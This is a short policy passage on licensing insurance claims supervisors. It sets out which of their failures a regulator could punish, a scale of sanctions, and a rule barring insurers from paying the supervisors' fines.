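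If she has all this, the regulator can fairly punish her for what she still controls, such as approving claims without reading them, signing a false statement about how many she read, lending out her login, or ignoring a clear alarm. It shouldn't punish honest mistakes on claims she read properly. A first offense might bring a warning and a retest, a second might bring suspension, and lying might bring revocation. Supervisors would then have little reason to hide errors or avoid the job.

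The insurer could also offset a fine by paying it for the supervisor. The UK already forbids financial firms to pay the fines that the FCA imposes on their staff, and a licensing law for supervisors would need the same rule. Suspension is harder to offset, because even if the insurer kept paying her, it would also have to pay someone else to cover her shifts.
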